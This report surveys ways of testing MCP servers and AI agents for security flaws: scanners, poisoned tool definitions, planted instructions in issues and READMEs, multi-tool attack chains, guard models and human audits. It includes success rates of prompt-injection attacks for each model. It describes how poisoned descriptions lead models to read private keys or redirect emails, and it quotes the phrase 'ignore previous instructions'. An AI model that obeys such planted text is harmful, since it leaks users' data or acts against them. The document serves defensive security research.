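The Act does not cover every official tool. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026. The Act covers software that users download and run themselves, but usually not software that they only reach remotely. It could therefore cover a filesystem server on the user's own computer but not a remote server with access to the same person's mail. The Act does cover remote processing that an installed product needs for one of its functions, if the product's manufacturer is responsible for that processing.

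Free open-source software, including many MCP servers, is generally exempt from the manufacturer's duties. The exemption can lapse if the publisher uses the software to make money from other products or services, so a free official server that connects to a paid service might lose it.

For products within its scope, the Act also limits the remaining risk a manufacturer may accept. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance requires manufacturers to measure that risk against the legal standard, not their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available safeguards are not enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, the maker of the code-hosting server might have to separate the comment tool from the read tool. Article 13 places no such duty on the firm that connects its 41 repositories, although only the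 firm knows what they contain.

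## How is a single tool tested for security flaws?

A tester can read a tool's code, scan its definition, run it on hostile input, try to get past its login and access checks, or let a real agent use it on data that contains an attack. The table shows these tests applied to the invented code-hosting server, whose three tools read files and issues, post comments, and delete repositories.

| Test | What the tester supplies | What the tester looks for | What a positive result proves |
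|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The server's source code | A route from the agent's input to a dangerous operation | Risky code exists, though an attacker may be unable to reach it |
| Definition scan | Tool names, descriptions and annotations | Text that gives the model orders | The text is suspicious, though a model may ignore it |
| Dynamic analysis | Malformed messages and forbidden file paths | Odd responses, delays, opened files, new connections | The flaw works in this version and set-up |
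| Login and access tests | No token, an expired token, another customer's token | Any answer other than a refusal | The server gives access it should withhold |
| Agent trial | An ordinary request and an issue with planted instructions | The calls the agent makes | The attack works on this model with this tool |

### Static analysis of code

Static analysis examines code without running it. The simplest kind is a fast search for risky patterns, such as a line that runs a system command. In March 2026 Huang and colleagues published a scanner, mcp-sec-audit, that took under two seconds to examine a malicious tool they had written as a test. The scanner correctly reported that the tool could run commands, use files and connect to the network.

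Searching code for risky patterns doesn't show whether an attacker can control the operation that was flagged. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for 31 patterns, then checked 42 findings by hand in each of seven classes. The scanner was right in 39 of 42 reports that a server had not fixed the version of an outside package, but in only 7 of 42 reports of command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a system command. The first flaw is visible in one line, while the second depends on where a value comes from and what the code does to it before it reaches the command. Across all seven classes, 56% of the checked findings were real. Kraishan conservatively counted undecidable cases as false alarms, but only one person labelled the findings.

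Taint analysis is a more thorough method that follows the agent's input through the tool's code. The analyst marks everything the agent can supply as tainted and lists the dangerous operations. A program then traces every route from tainted input to a dangerous operation and discards those that pass through an adequate check. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a route with no adequate check in bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a computer. Bytebot's file-writing tool copied the file path from the agent's call into a command that ran with administrator privileges. An attacker could write a "path" that ended the command early and started another.

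Some of these routes still can't be exploited, so VIPER-MCP also has an agent try to exploit each one and rewords the prompt after every failure. In one case, the agent kept correcting the attacker's strange-looking path, which made it harmless, and took up to seven rounds to pass it on unchanged. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. In a sample of 500 servers, the full process took an average of about 15 minutes per server.

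Static analysis requires source code in a language the scanner supports. An outside tester often cannot see the code of a company's remote server, and even with the code cannot be sure the company is running that version.

### Scanning definitions for hidden instructions

Because the model reads a tool's definition before calling it, testers check this text for instructions that don't belong there. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes Corvus, a test program that looks for 47 known attack phrasings, such as "ignore previous instructions". Such searches can mistake a warning for an attack, so Kraishan had to write exceptions for descriptions that tell the model never to treat some text as an instruction.

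Attackers can also avoid the well-known phrases. To find out how models respond to more plausible wording, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built a benchmark from 45 working MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. Each test case adds one poisoned tool to a server's list and pairs it with a harmless user request. The poisoned tool itself never has to run, because its description tells the model to misuse a genuine tool. The attacks follow three patterns:

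- The poisoned tool claims to do what the user wants, such as tell the time, but its description demands that the model first read a private key file.
- The tool poses as a security check and sets a rule for other tasks, such as reading the key before any file operation.
- The tool's description changes a detail of a genuine call, such as the recipient of an email.

Language models drafted the cases from examples. The researchers then checked by hand that a real tool could carry out each attack and that the drafts contained no made-up parameters. They report 1,348 cases in total, but their breakdown by pattern adds up to 1,497.

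Wang and colleagues found that an effective poisoned description states when to act, what to do and a plausible reason for doing it. They also tried putting commands from an older benchmark in tool definitions. These commands, which had been written to appear in tool results and contained only the action, almost never worked. A tester therefore can't reuse attacks on tool results to test definitions. Changing a detail of a genuine tool call was the most effective pattern, with an average success rate of 46.7% on the models of 2025.

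Huang and colleagues ran the scanner mcp-sec-audit on 491 samples from MCPTox, and it flagged 367 (74.7%). They also report a 100% detection rate, but this counts only samples that contain the scanner's own indicators, so it is true almost by definition.

A flag did not necessarily mean that the scanner had recognised the attack. Its most common finding (179 of 663) was that a tool could write files, which many harmless tools can also do. It reported prompt injection only 87 times. The risk ratings were even less useful. The scanner rated 92.3% of samples as low risk, 7.7% as medium and none as high, so a platform that blocked only high-risk tools would have let every sample through. The average score was just under 10 out of 100. The score adds up a tool's capabilities, and an attacker who only wants to redirect an email needs very few.

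### Dynamic analysis with hostile input

Dynamic analysis means running the tool in isolation and recording what it does. Corvus sends several kinds of input that a normal agent would not:

- **Malformed messages.** Corvus sends the wrong protocol version, leaves out a required field or calls a method that doesn't exist. A sound server returns a standard error, while a flawed one may reveal internal file paths.
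- **Forbidden paths.** Corvus requests a system file such as `../../etc/passwd` and compares the response with a normal one.
- **Internal addresses.** Corvus gives the server the address of a service that only machines inside the same cloud can reach. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3, which suggested that it had tried to connect.
- **Changed definitions.** Corvus requests the list of tools, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and requests the list again. An unannounced change counts as a finding, but a server that waits a week before changing would pass.

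A delay can have innocent causes, so Padilla reviewed the stronger findings by hand and built a working demonstration for the serious ones. He tested 414 live servers and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. He doesn't report how many flaws Corvus missed.

The dynamic part of mcp-sec-audit runs a server in a container, an isolated environment on the tester's machine, and sends it attack strings. A monitor in the operating system records the files the server opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. This works whatever language the server is written in. Huang and colleagues tested both parts of their scanner on nine servers that another group had deliberately made vulnerable.

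| Vulnerable server | Language | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tools for a workspace | Python | 29.0 | 48.5 |
| Wikipedia lookup | Python | 15.0 | 34.2 |
| Malicious code execution | JavaScript | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Exposed secrets and personal data | JavaScript | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Indirect prompt injection | JavaScript | 0.0 | 60.7 |
| Indirect prompt injection, remote | JavaScript | 0.0 | 60.7 |
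| Malicious tools | JavaScript | 0.0 | 60.7 |
| Misleading name | JavaScript | 0.0 | 60.7 |
| Outdated packages | JavaScript | 0.0 | 60.7 |

Static analysis flagged two servers and dynamic analysis flagged all nine. The scanner's static analysis cannot read JavaScript, but it flagged both of the servers it could read, so the gap is mostly due to its limited language support.

The dynamic result is also weaker than it looks. Five servers with different flaws got exactly the same score, and the server that runs malicious code scored only 4.6 points higher. Attack strings seem unlikely to reveal a misleading name or an outdated package, so the monitor may have recorded only what any JavaScript server does when it starts up in the container.

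Huang and colleagues didn't test mcp-sec-audit on any harmless JavaScript servers, though a few would have shown whether it simply flags everything. A scanner that did would also get nine out of nine. *Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of scanners for AI model files, reports that two of the three scanners flagged all 50 harmless controls. mcp-sec-audit is designed to report what a server can do, and a harmless server can have risky capabilities too, so flagging one wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. But in that case the nine detections don't show that it found nine flaws.

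### Tests of login and access rules

A remote MCP server is a web service that accepts requests from any program, as PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out. A tester can therefore send it requests directly, without using an agent.

*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) distinguishes faults in authentication, token validation and authorization, and a tester checks for each with a different request. To test authentication, the tester sends a request without a token. To test token validation, the tester sends an expired token or one that belongs to another service. To test authorization, the tester sends a valid token and asks for something its owner isn't allowed to see, such as another customer's tasks on Asana's server.

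The tester should also call tools that the server leaves off a user's list. PortSwigger warns that a server may hide a tool without blocking calls to it. A server may also wrongly accept a session ID as proof of who is sending messages, when the ID only labels a series of them.

A server can pass all these tests and still fail to distinguish one agent from another. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), some servers never check permission, many check once and store the result, and fewer check again for each new caller. To detect a stored approval, the tester has to approve one agent and then make a call from a second, unapproved agent.

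In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55% of which offered their tools without any login. Most of those they sampled were demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one company's internal server exposed over 5,000 customer records.

They also examined servers that use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. They recorded the messages exchanged during a login, checked them for known mistakes, and sent their own requests to confirm flaws that the recording could not show. They found 325 flaws across the 119 servers they could test, with at least one in every server. However, those 119 came from a group of 2,428, and the researchers had to exclude 316 servers because of strict company access controls,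 so the servers they tested may well have been less secure than the rest. The study also covers MCP servers in general, so its rates may not hold for official tools.

### Trials with a real agent

None of these tests shows whether a model will obey an instruction hidden in a bug report. To test that, the tester has to run an agent somewhere safe, because an agent in a live system that follows a planted instruction to send an email will really send it. AWS's *Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* therefore recommends testing a separate copy of the agent, with its own memory and credentials and, where possible, mock versions of outside services.

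*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) builds each trial from a scenario, a type of attack and a wording of the prompt. It records the messages between the agent and the server and runs fixed checks on them. The earlier trial with an invented password on the code-hosting server fits this design.

In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (October 2026) compared nine models in such trials, keeping everything else about the agent the same. They tested 25 types of attack in five scenarios each and ran every scenario three times per model, for a total of 3,375 trials. On average the attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time, ranging from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3. The average includes attacks that no model could have stopped, such as one that redirected the network connection and succeeded in every trial.

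The following four attacks reached the model through tool definitions, tool results or files. Each figure for a single model comes from 15 trials.

| Attack | All nine models | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definition demands an unnecessary extra call | 51.9% | 40.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| A definition changes details of the user's request | 43.0% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 93.3% |
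| A tool result contains an attack | 61.5% | 20.0% | 46.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| A file contains hidden instructions | 53.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |

The same tool can therefore be fairly safe with one model and dangerous with another, and a platform that changes its model has to repeat the trials. Several of these models already have successors. The rates also depend on the scoring, because a language model scored the trials for 15 of the 25 attack types. When a second model scored the same trials, its results matched the first model's 84.2% of the time.

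Birhan and colleagues also tested a guard model, a separate model with no tools that reads incoming text and either allows or blocks it. It checked the user's request, each tool definition and each tool result. On a subset of eight attacks and four models, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 80.6% to 41.2%.

The guard stopped every attack that relied on a mismatch between a tool's definition and its behaviour, but it didn't help against definitions that changed details of the user's request. Those attacks succeeded in 11 of 20 trials without the guard and 12 of 20 with it. The guard read each definition only when the tool was first registered, so it would miss a later change. It also read a tool's result only after the tool had run, which is too late to stop an email or a deletion.

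### Judging a component by its system calls

An agent's log may not show what a tool did. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that is supposed to refresh stored data but also uploads the user's private keys. The agent's log shows only that one command finished successfully, while the operating system's records show a program opening a key file and connecting to an unfamiliar address.

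These records consist of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. AgentSpy, published in October 2026, runs an agent in a virtual machine and checks its system calls against fixed rules. It raises an alert if any program reads secrets, changes files outside the agent's workspace, runs code from an untrusted location, gains extra privileges or contacts an address not on an approved list.

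Bühler and colleagues tested these rules on agent skills whose instructions told the agent to run a malicious script. They ran five attacks five times each, along with 25 comparison runs with that instruction removed. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 attack runs. AgentSpy caught 14 of those and raised no false alarms in the 32 runs in which no attack took place.

In all four misses, a script added the attacker's address to a project's settings as a place to send code. This broke none of the rules, because the change stayed inside the workspace and nothing used the network. The harm would come later, when the agent sent code to that address.

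In seven more runs the agent never ran the malicious script, so there was nothing to detect. In total, 11 of the 25 runs with a malicious skill ended without an alert, so a tester who ran each skill only once could easily have approved a malicious one. Bühler and colleagues did not test MCP servers. Their method should also work on a server on the tester's own machine, but a tester cannot record the system calls of a server that another company runs.

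### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

Suppose a platform scans 200 servers, 20 of which have a flaw. The scanner flags 15 of the servers with a flaw and 18 of the 180 servers without one.

- The 18 sound servers it flags are false positives, a rate of 18/180 = 10%.
- The 5 flawed servers it passes are false negatives, a rate of 5/20 = 25%.
- Recall is the share of flawed servers that it catches: 15/20 = 75%.
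- Precision is the share of flagged servers that really are flawed: 15/33 = 45%.

The scanner passes 167 servers, of which 5 (3%) are flawed. In this case, a clean result lowers the chance that a server is flawed from 10% to 3%.

Sun and colleagues tested scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had checked and found sound. They compared VIPER-MCP with Cisco's scanner, which mainly judges tool descriptions, and with MCPSafetyScanner, which uses language models to probe a running server.

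| Scanner | Flawed servers missed | Sound servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 95 of 130 (73.1%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 of 130 (63.8%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) |
| VIPER-MCP | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 0 of 130 (0%) |

At these rates, Cisco's scanner would flag about 5 of the platform's 20 flawed servers and 44 of its 180 sound ones. It would pass the other 151, and 15 of those would be flawed. That is 10%, the same share as before the scan, so the platform would learn almost nothing from a clean result. MCPSafetyScanner did worse, flagging sound servers more often than flawed ones.

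The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had itself discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%. The test also covered only coding flaws that let an agent's input reach a dangerous operation. Cisco's scanner might do better on poisoned definitions, which Sun and colleagues did not include.

A low number of flaws among files that pass a scan can be misleading too. Kraishan inspected 120 files that the pattern scanner had not flagged and found real problems in only two. But most files have no flaws, so a scanner that never flagged anything could also do well on this measure.

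Even an accurate scanner finds only what its rules describe. VIPER-MCP has no rule for attacks on database queries, and AgentSpy had none for the altered project settings. Testing a single server cannot reveal a leak that requires two servers working together.

Scanners sometimes report a clean result for a tool they haven't examined. In *Beyond F1*, one scanner classified 67 cases correctly but returned no result for the other 68. A platform can handle such cases safely if the scanner reports them as unexamined. The static part of mcp-sec-audit instead gave 0.0, its best possible score, to seven deliberately vulnerable servers that it could not read.

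## What does testing tools one at a time miss?

Suppose a server has two tools. One writes text to a file. The other runs commands but blocks any that contain a forbidden word, such as the one for deleting files. A tester who examined the tools separately could pass both, because the first only creates files and the second blocks dangerous commands. However, an agent can use the first tool to write a program that deletes files and the second to run it. The filter doesn't block this command because it contains only the program's name.

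Zha, Li and colleagues found this pair of tools on a real server and reproduced the attack on an isolated machine (*Agent Smith in Action*, 2026). The attack is an example of a tool chain, a sequence of tool calls in which one call uses what an earlier call produced or changed.

### Why the link is missing from the code

In ordinary software, an analyst can trace which function calls which. But the file-writing tool never calls the command tool, so a program that maps function calls finds no connection between the two tools, even with the complete source code. The agent connects them at run time by choosing which tool to call next, and it may choose differently on the next run. Taint analysis of the file-writing tool would follow the attacker's text as far as the file and stop there.

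*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways data can pass between tools. The agent can copy one tool's output into the next call, as when a search returns a web address and the agent gives it to a download tool. Or one tool can save data in a file, database or cache that another reads later. In the paper's example, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a patch, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they run a stranger's code on the user's machine.

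Sometimes an earlier tool only creates the conditions for a later one to cause harm. Zha and colleagues tested a browser server that let an agent open an attacker's web page, click its file-selection button, and upload a private file from the user's computer. Opening pages and clicking seem harmless, and the upload tool is meant to upload chosen files. The server's vendor at first considered the report out of scope, but about two weeks later it fixed how the upload tool handled file paths.

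Spera proved that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, and *Runaway Reaction* (2026) gives a similar proof for agent skills, but neither proof shows how often this happens. *When Safe Skills Collide* gives an estimate. Its 651 skills that each passed inspection alone form 211,575 possible pairs, and its scanner flagged 22.25% of those pairs for matching at least one forbidden combination. A human reviewer checked 200 of the matches. Weighted by how common each combination was, about 18% were real risks and the rest were false alarms. That implies about 14,000 real matches in one catalogue, and checking skills one at a time would miss all of them.

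### How SCAN-MCP looks for chains

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, published in November 2026, to find chains among the tools of a single MCP server. It works in six steps:

1. **Find each tool's code.** Developers register tools in many languages and styles, so a language model proposes which function belongs to which tool. SCAN-MCP accepts the proposal only if it matches the source code, then collects that function and the local functions it calls.
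2. **Summarise each tool.** The model lists where the tool gets its data and which sensitive operations it performs, such as writing a file or running a command.
3. **Look for links.** For every ordered pair of tools, the model judges whether the first could supply something the second uses, or make the second possible. Each yes becomes an arrow in a graph.
4. **Filter the chains.** SCAN-MCP keeps a chain only if it starts with untrusted input, ends in an operation that could harm the server or expose data, passes data at least once and has no more than four tools.
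5. **Write a test.** The model drafts the calls, their inputs and a visible effect to look for, such as a new file. At this point the chain becomes a report.
6. **Try it.** An analyst runs the test in an isolated virtual machine. The report becomes a confirmed flaw only if the predicted effect occurs.

In the opening example, the third step draws an arrow from the file-writing tool to the command tool. The chain passes the filter because it starts with text an attacker can supply and ends in a command.

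The third step takes much more work on large servers, because a server with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs. That is 72 pairs for nine tools and 462 for 22. Most servers have fewer than ten tools, so the work is usually manageable.

### What SCAN-MCP found

Zha and colleagues collected 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025, then ran the first five steps on them. SCAN-MCP left out about 11% of the tools because it could not match them to their code. Of its 27,123 reports, 8,422 (31%) were about chains.

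The flaws in these reports are unconfirmed. A language model wrote the tests, and nobody ran most of them. Some reports also overlap. Zha and colleagues grouped the 8,422 chain reports by server version, final tool and type of flaw, which left 6,848 groups.

Analysts tried to reproduce all 150 reports that SCAN-MCP produced for a sample of 100 servers. They succeeded with 105 of 130 single-tool reports (81%) and 19 of 20 chain reports (95%). The true rates may be slightly higher, because the analysts also counted a report as unconfirmed when they lacked something needed to test it, such as access to an outside service.

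The 95% confirmation rate can't be assumed to hold for all 8,422 chain reports. The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers, and none of the 20 sampled reports came from a server with 50 or more tools, which produced 31% of the chain reports in the full collection.

Zha and colleagues also checked whether the 19 confirmed flaws needed a chain. For each one, they restored the same clean starting state and called only the last tool, with the same privileges. They tried valid, repeated and encoded inputs. The harmful effect appeared in none of the 19 cases.

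This control matters because a tester would naturally concentrate on the last tool, which does the damage. In these cases, testing that tool alone would have found nothing. The result doesn't rule out the possibility that some other input would have worked, and an experienced reviewer might still have objected to a command filter that relies on forbidden words.

### What SCAN-MCP missed

Zha and colleagues ran four other scanners on the same 100 servers and checked their reports in the same way.

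| Scanner | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, which searches code for risky patterns | 27 of 141 | No reports |
| Tencent's A.I.G, which uses a language model | 70 of 191 | No reports |
| Cisco's scanner, in a mode that compares code with descriptions | 0 of 2 | No reports |
| SCAN-MCP's language model, used alone | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 |
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 |

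The first three examined each tool individually, so they could not have reported a chain. The model used on its own could report chains, but it confirmed only six, all of which SCAN-MCP also found.

SCAN-MCP's reports were the most reliable, but it missed many real flaws. A.I.G found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, and the model alone found 44 that SCAN-MCP missed. SCAN-MCP found 105 of the 149 confirmed single-tool flaws that it and the model alone found between them, so it caught at most 70% of the single-tool flaws on these servers.

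Some of the losses came from the SCAN-MCP filters that check the model's proposals against the code. Without these filters, SCAN-MCP produced 519 reports, of which analysts confirmed 168. With them, it produced 150 reports, of which analysts confirmed 124. The filters removed 325 reports that analysts could not confirm, but they also removed 44 real flaws, including eight chains.

The overall recall is unknown because there is no complete list of the flaws on these servers to measure it against. Zha and colleagues point out that both versions of SCAN-MCP can miss a chain if the model fails to identify a link in the third step.

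### Running the chain through an agent

Zha and colleagues' analysts called the tools themselves, so their confirmations show that a server allows a chain of tool calls, but not that an agent would carry it out.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents with 998 tools in total. Their program, ChainFuzzer, starts from tools that perform dangerous operations and works backwards to find other tools that could pass data to them. It then writes a request that should lead the agent through this chain of tools, and revises the request until the agent completes the chain five times in a row.

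In a sample of 200 chains, agents completed the intended chain in only 27% of runs with the first version of the request and in 95% after revision.

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 flaws, of which 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. When Wu and colleagues turned off the search for chains, it found only 63. These results support testing chains of tools, but the agents probably need fewer than 365 separate repairs. The flaws ended in at most 199 dangerous tools, so fixing one tool could remove several flaws. In 225 cases the attack came from the user's own request, which is a serious problem for an agent that serves the public but less serious for one that only its owner can use.

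### How AgentLens tests whole agents

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) presents AgentLens, which is meant for developers who want to test an agent before deploying it. AgentLens first maps the agent's components and how they pass data and control to each other. It then adds known or suspected weaknesses to this map, along with the agent's defences, such as input checks and requests for human approval.

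AgentLens then looks for paths by which outside content entering the agent could reach a sensitive operation. For each path, a language model writes a realistic task of up to five turns containing an attack. AgentLens runs the agent on this task with its normal defences on. Lv and colleagues decided in advance what would count as a violation for each type of flaw, and security experts reviewed the results.

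AgentLens found 70 paths and triggered 44 flaws in five open-source coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code), taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the flaws have CVE numbers so far. One of these, in Roo-Code, lets a malicious MCP server steer the agent through the text the server returns.

A flaw in Aider shows how two weaknesses can combine. In the test, a project's README file, which normally explains how to use the project, gave an internal cloud address as the location of some documentation. Aider asked the user to confirm before fetching the address. After the user agreed, one function passed the address to another, and neither checked where it led. This is server-side request forgery, the same type of flaw as in Google's and JPMorgan's servers. The confirmation didn't prevent it, because a user who approves a request for documentation may not recognise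 an internal address.

The simulated user in this test also told Aider directly to fetch the address. So the test proves that Aider lacked a necessary check, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would be tricked by the attack.

### Why a triggered flaw is stronger evidence

A dangerous line of code can do harm only if the attacker's text reaches the agent, the model chooses the tools the attack needs and passes the text on in a form that still works, and the agent's defences let it through. Reading the code cannot show whether all of this will happen, because some of it depends on what the model does.

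If a tester triggers the flaw through the agent's normal workflow, every step needed to trigger it has happened at least once with that model and those settings. The developer can repeat the same steps after the repair to check whether it worked. Failing to trigger a flaw is much weaker evidence, because a different request or model might succeed.

Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with two earlier methods, and manually checked what each one reported.

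| Agent | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, a program for building AI applications | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Agent Audit is a static scanner for an agent's code and settings. In *Agent Audit*, Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report that it found 40 of 42 flaws in their own set of examples, with six false alarms. But it follows data only within a single function, and it cannot determine whether an agent will ever reach the code it flags. In Langflow, for instance, it reported harmless dummy keys in test files as leaked credentials.

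AgentFuzz, described in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), runs the agent. It sends a request, observes how close the agent comes to a dangerous operation, and adjusts the request. In its original evaluation, it found 34 flaws in 20 agents, including three in Langflow. But it looks for flaws that a single request can trigger. When Liu and colleagues reviewed 83 places in the code that AgentFuzz had not flagged, they found one real flaw, in which the agent stored the attacker's text and used it only after a second message. AgentLens can find such flaws because its tasks have several turns. On Aider, none of AgentFuzz's 30 initial requests reached a dangerous operation.

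The comparison covers only two agents, and Lv and colleagues ran it to evaluate their own method. AgentFuzz was also designed for agents that run as web services, but Aider runs in a programmer's terminal.

In a separate test, AgentLens found 15 of 20 publicly known flaws that Lv and colleagues had collected from an agent called OpenClaw, which gives some idea of how much it misses. The training data for the model it used, Claude Opus 4.6, might have included descriptions of these flaws. But without AgentLens, the same model found none in one attempt and two in each of two others, so the training data alone probably doesn't explain the result. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the five coding agents, and agents built for other kinds of work may have different ones.

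### Servers the developer has never seen

The developer of an official server can use SCAN-MCP to check how the server's tools combine. But SCAN-MCP leaves out chains that cross from one server to another, and users often connect several servers to the same agent.

This gap matters because an attacker would usually need tools from more than one server to cause a leak. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) checked 1,360 servers for three abilities that together allow a leak: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. They found that 370 servers had at least one tool with one of these abilities, but only two servers had all three.

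Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains, nine of which combined different servers, and ran each ten times with automatic approval of tool calls. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs leaked data. One chain, which combined a Gmail server with the MCP project's official servers for fetching web pages and reading files, leaked data in eight of its ten runs. The only chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work planner and a catalogue of music collections, which an agent would have little reason to use together.

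The attacks' success also depended heavily on the model. In a separate test of the chain with Gmail, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the planted instructions. A developer cannot choose users' other servers or count on them having a resistant model.

The developer also cannot test every combination. Testing its server with each of the others in Zha and colleagues' collection would take 10,120 tests. Testing it with two other servers at a time, as in most of Zhao and colleagues' chains, would take about 51 million. The developer would have to repeat each test for different models and whenever a server changed.

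The risk depends on which combination of tools a particular user has installed. *When Safe Skills Collide* proposes checking for forbidden combinations at installation, when the full set is known. Its check takes less than a millisecond, but it covers only the ten combinations on its list and would produce many false alarms. Users know which servers they have connected, but *Trivial Trojans* (2025) notes that they have no immediate way to set security boundaries between those servers.

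## Why is a human audit required, and what can it miss?

A scanner that examined Anthropic's git server could have reported that one tool created repositories, as described. But someone has to know what the server is for to notice that it didn't need this tool, which is the usual argument for a human audit.

The NSA advises organisations that have a code audit process to apply it to MCP servers "using the most stringent review profile", particularly for newer integrations. The advice isn't binding, and each organisation has to decide what its strictest profile contains. Organisations also need access to the code to follow the advice.

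### An audit step by step

Suppose an auditor at the invented code-hosting company has to decide whether to release its MCP server. According to its description, the server helps users keep up with bug reports. It has tools for reading, commenting and deleting, and requires each user to provide a token that covers every repository. The auditor has the source code, the tool definitions, the risk assessment and a scanner's report.

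1. **Compare the purpose with the code and the permissions.** The auditor writes down what each tool is for, then looks for code that does something else and for permissions that no tool needs. Keeping up with bug reports doesn't involve deleting repositories, so the developer has to justify the delete tool.
2. **Trace the sensitive operations.** The auditor starts from each line that deletes, publishes or opens private data and works back to the agent's input, looking for the check that should stand between them. Error handling and similar tools deserve particular attention. Anthropic's filesystem server went wrong in its error handling, and JPMorgan's server checked web addresses in only one of its two fetching tools.
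3. **Try to misuse the tool.** The auditor requests another customer's repository, tries to delete something with a read-only token, and pastes private text into a public comment.
4. **Confirm or dismiss the scanner's findings.** For each one, the auditor either reproduces the problem or writes down why it isn't one.
5. **Record conditions.** The record names the version, the permissions the tool may have, the tools it must not share an agent with, and the changes that would require a new audit.
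6. **Approve or refuse.** An auditor who cannot stop the release is only an adviser.

In this example, the scanner reports three problems and misses a fourth.

| Scanner's report | What the auditor finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A tool can delete repositories | True, but the server's purpose doesn't call for it | Remove the tool |
| A system command includes the agent's input | The code accepts only three fixed words as input | Dismiss, citing the line that restricts the input |
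| A definition gives the model an order | The text tells the model not to obey instructions in bug reports | Dismiss |
| Nothing about the comment tool | An agent can use it to publish text from a private repository | Approve only with a token for a single repository |

### Judging what a tool should do

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, considers insight into "real risk" the most valuable result of manual review. Its *CRV2 Introduction* says that a person can understand the context of a flaw, and so can estimate how likely an attack is and how it would affect the business. A scanner may find a delete function but not show whether the company wants one.

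This argument was stronger when scanners only matched patterns. A language model can compare a tool's description with its code, and Tencent has built a scanner that does this for agent skills. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill that reads a `.env` file, which often contains passwords. Reading the file may be legitimate if the skill manages settings, but is suspicious otherwise.

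The model still can't account for what nobody has written down. For example, the code-hosting server's files don't show whether the company wants agents to delete repositories. Anthropic admits that OSS Scanner, its free service for open-source projects, has a similar problem and can get a project's security assumptions wrong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). A project's maintainers can specify which inputs the service should treat as hostile and how it should rate severity. Someone has to make those decisions, but a model can then apply them to every later version.

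### Confirming what a scanner reports

Scanners also raise false alarms. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that only 65% of reports from Semgrep and 61% from CodeQL, another static scanner, were correct. Semgrep's overall results were close to the human reviewers', even though it often disagreed with them about individual samples. Even with SCAN-MCP, analysts could not confirm 26 of 150 reports.

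The latest language models seem to do better. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses the company's strongest models to look for flaws in widely used software. Six outside security firms try to reproduce findings in open-source projects, judge their severity and write reports for the maintainers. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Penetration testers, who attack systems to find their flaws, also checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner. They judged 85 ready to report, 11 genuine but duplicate, and one invalid.

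Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had a very different experience. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had looked into 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a decision. So 76% of the 25 he had settled were not vulnerabilities.

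Part of the gap comes from what counts as valid. Anthropic's 94.2% includes real bugs that someone had already reported, and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because the project doesn't try to withstand attacks that use them. The figure also relies on the security firms' judgement, not the maintainers'. Curl is only one project, and people have examined it for decades, so Stenberg's figure may not hold for other projects.

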